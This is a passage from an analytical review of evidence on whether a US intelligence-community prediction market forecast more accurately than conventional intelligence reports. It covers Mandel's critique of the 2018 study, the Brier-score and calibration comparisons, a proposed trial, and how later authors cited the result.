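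In their reply, Lehner and Stastny wrote that combining independent forecasts mathematically tends to work better than reaching a consensus through collaboration. This is a narrower claim than the 2018 paper's general statement that crowds beat experts. But forecasts in a market are not fully independent, because traders see the current price before they trade. ICPM traders could also read one another's reasons.

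### Other differences between the market and the reports

Mandel listed several other differences that could have given the market an advantage. One was that traders chose their own questions, whereas managers usually assign or help shape report topics. The study scored the market on all 99 questions, including hard ones, but each price came from people who had decided the question was worth their time.

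The people trading on the market weren't necessarily the best informed. In a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, christian.r, a co-author of a white paper on forecasting platforms, wrote that analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have used it to bet on the rouble.

The traders were also volunteers, and only a small share of US analysts took part. Mandel suspected that the market attracted people who liked forecasting, were comfortable with numbers and forecast better than their colleagues. If so, asking each of them for forecasts individually might have worked nearly as well as the market. This is more plausible because the readers nearly tied with the market.

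Traders also learned whether their forecasts were right, which could have taught them to correct their mistakes. This explanation fits the data less well, because the market's forecasts still implied about twice as many events as occurred.

Traders could also give exact probabilities, while the reports described likelihood in words. Mandel noted that superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, prefer finely graded numerical scales.

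Finally, analysts have to defend the judgments in their reports to managers and policymakers, which may make them too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found that Canadian analysts were underconfident (their probabilities were too close to 50%), and more so on subjects that mattered more to policy. The imputed probabilities in the 2018 study don't clearly show this pattern. Too many events in the lowest probability band happened and too few in the highest, which suggests overconfidence, although those two bands contain only 24 questions.

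An agency that wants better reports needs to know which of these differences produced the market's lead. If it was the exact numbers, analysts could add numbers to their reports. If it was the volunteers, the agency could identify the best of them and ask for their forecasts directly. The cause may not matter to an agency that is only deciding whether to consult a market, since a market comes with volunteers and frequent updates.

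*Are markets more accurate than polls* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that separated some of these causes. The researchers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock that won the IARPA tournament. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market, so the volunteers could not choose the method they preferred. Before placing an order, each trader had to state a probability for the event. The researchers could then compare prices with the same traders' stated beliefs, based on the same information.

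| Forecast | Mean Brier score (0 to 2 scale) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also moved toward 0% or 100% | 0.210 |

These scores cover 113 questions and use a version of the Brier score that gives values twice as large as the one in the 2018 study. The market was more accurate than the plain average, but discarding old answers closed about three fifths of that gap. With all three adjustments, the stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices, though the difference between 0.210 and 0.227 was not statistically significant.

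The experiment shows that a market can beat a simple average largely because its information is more recent. It doesn't show that a poll would do equally well without a market, because the traders could see the price when they stated their beliefs.

### What the tests for newer information leave open

Stastny and Lehner tested only one of these rival explanations, fresher information. The market's lead shrank from 0.170 to 0.017 as posting delays grew, which counts against that explanation.

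But the researchers did not assign the delays at random. If the questions posted late concerned slow-moving subjects, traders may have learned little during the extra weeks. The analysis also leaves out the time between when a question was posted and when the reader answered it, during which traders could keep learning.

The pattern is also a problem for the crowd explanation. If the market's method caused its lead, the lead shouldn't almost disappear on questions posted after more than 50 days. The market was closer to the outcome on 14 of those 24 questions and the imputed probabilities on 10, compared with 18 and 4 for questions posted within 35 days. Chance may explain part of the decline. If the gaps vary as much in the late group as they do overall, the late group's average gap of 0.017 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 in either direction.

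Their other test let readers update the imputed probabilities to account for current events. This made both sides' information equally recent but not equal in amount, because each reader knew only what one busy analyst had picked up, while the market price could reflect what hundreds of traders knew.

The updated imputations may not have captured everything the readers knew, since their mean error was 0.394, compared with 0.371 for the readers' initial personal forecasts. It would have been a better test to ask the analysts who wrote the reports to update their own forecasts on the day the researchers recorded the market price.

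### The trial Mandel proposed

Mandel wanted the intelligence agencies to sponsor a trial in which individual analysts or small teams would answer a set of questions using their usual methods, and the same questions would go on the market. Nobody would then have to infer a forecast from a whole report. Some analysts would answer with the seven standard probability terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' analytic standards. Others would give numbers from the start.

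Researchers would still have to convert the seven terms into numbers. Mandel suggested asking the analysts, or real or mock consumers of intelligence, which percentage best matched each term. Researchers could also use the midpoint of the range the directive gives for each term. For example, the directive defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so the midpoint is 67.5%.

The different versions would help separate causes that the 2018 study combined. If the verbal forecasts scored worse with the consumers' percentages than with the analysts' own, the difference would measure the accuracy lost in communication. If analysts who gave numbers still did worse than the market, verbal forecasts couldn't be the reason, but self-selection could, because the market would consist of volunteers. To rule out self-selection, the agencies would have to assign analysts at random to the market or to conventional work,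 but Mandel did not specify random assignment.

The trial would also need more questions than the 2018 study. Mandel's published figures imply that the difference between the market's Brier score and one reader's score on the same question has a standard deviation of about 0.3. With that much variation, a trial would need roughly 170 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.064, which was the market's lead over the imputed probabilities. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take nearly 800. Teams of analysts would probably produce less variable scores, so a trial using them would need fewer questions.

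Mandel's design would lose the main attraction of the 2018 study, which was that it scored the forecasts agencies actually publish. Analysts who know they are in a forecasting trial may think harder about probabilities than they do when writing a report. Mandel thought such trials were simple in principle, and that the main difficulty was that the agencies rarely allow them.

### Scores based on the analysts' own numbers

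Mandel's earlier work with Alan Barnes had used real reports without imputation. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 in 10 for "almost certain". Their managers reviewed these judgments, and the finished reports contained only the words.

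Mandel and Barnes had two outside experts determine which events had happened. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event a probability equal to the overall share that happened would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numbered forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but including them with partial credit raised the mean score only to 0.090.

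This looks much better than the 0.188 that Mandel calculated for the US market, but the questions were different. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing "apples and oranges". A weather forecaster can get a good Brier score more easily in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many were easy. Experts had rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers asked what the experts were comparing them with.

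The Canadian analysts also assigned probabilities to statements they had written themselves, whereas the readers in 2018 had to judge events the researchers had defined.

Stastny and Lehner compared the calibration of their forecasts with four earlier studies, including the Canadian one and a 2009 conference paper by Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan. The table adds the square root of each calibration index, which gives the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened.

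| Study | Source of the probabilities | Calibration index | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stastny and Lehner | Readers of reports | 0.097 | 31 points |
| Stastny and Lehner | Market | 0.047 | 22 points |
| Tetlock (2005) | Experts' own numbers | 0.025 | 16 points |
| Lehner and colleagues (2012) | Readers of reports | 0.018 | 13 points |
| Mandel and Barnes | Analysts' own numbers | 0.016 | 13 points |
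| Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan (2009) | Experts' own numbers | 0.014 | 12 points |

The 2012 study also relied on readers, yet its calibration was about as good as the Canadian analysts'. Imputation therefore doesn't always produce poor calibration. The 2018 market involved no imputation but was worse calibrated than all four earlier studies. Both comparisons support Stastny and Lehner's suspicion that their questions were unusually difficult. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the imputed probabilities did worse than the market, since both covered the same events.

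Mandel later found stronger evidence that forecasts can lose accuracy when people read them. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reported that Canadian forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to them, but substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretations of the verbal terms. This makes Mandel's explanation of the 2018 gap more plausible, although it can't show how accurate the American analysts' forecasts were before anyone read them. Mandel and Irwin recommended putting numeric probabilities in the forecasts.

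### Later uses of the result

We found no trial like the one Mandel proposed, no later comment by him on the 2018 study, and no new use of its result from 2023 to 2026. The ICPM closed after its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues report that the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market while it was running.

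Samotin and colleagues treated the market's greater accuracy as established. They wrote that its forecasts were "subsequently found to be more accurate" than those in traditional reports, and cited only Stastny and Lehner for this. Their bibliography doesn't include Mandel's commentary.

The omission affects their argument because they were trying to explain why the agencies had neglected a tool that worked. They classified 48% of their interviewees as saying that analysts or policymakers did not appreciate how accurate crowd forecasts were. If the market's lead over the reports is uncertain, an analyst who saw little value in its prices wasn't necessarily uninformed. Their two more common explanations, bureaucratic politics (60% of interviewees) and decision makers' lack of interest in probability estimates (56%), depend less on the 2018 result.

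The review by technicalities and colleagues for the research consultancy Arb Research was more cautious. It raised Mandel's doubts about the readers in a note that also mentioned the reply.

The review gave more attention to a study by the IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, in which the ICPM represented intelligence analysts instead of the crowd. They compared its forecasts with those of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

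That method took recent probabilities from selected volunteers, gave more weight to volunteers with better records, and moved the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, which can exaggerate the chosen method's advantage. However, they said several other methods came within 2% of it. When the project's volunteers traded in their own market, they were about as accurate as the analysts in the ICPM. Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts.

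The study doesn't show whether the ICPM beat the reports, because it didn't score any reports. Later descriptions made this easy to miss. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), including Mandel, wrote in *How generalizable is good judgment* that superforecasters had outperformed "U.S. intelligence analysts" by roughly 30%. The analysts were ICPM traders, and according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the winning forecasts came from a mixture of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers.

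Accuracy results from different studies cannot be reliably combined to rank forecasting methods when the forecasts were on different questions. If the market beat the reports and the project beat the market, combining the two studies would suggest that the project beat the reports by even more. Similar reasoning can also favour conventional analysis. Tetlock and Mellers wrote that the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts, whose forecasts came from ordinary intelligence reports. Combined with Goldstein's result, this would suggest that conventional analysts were more accurate than the market.
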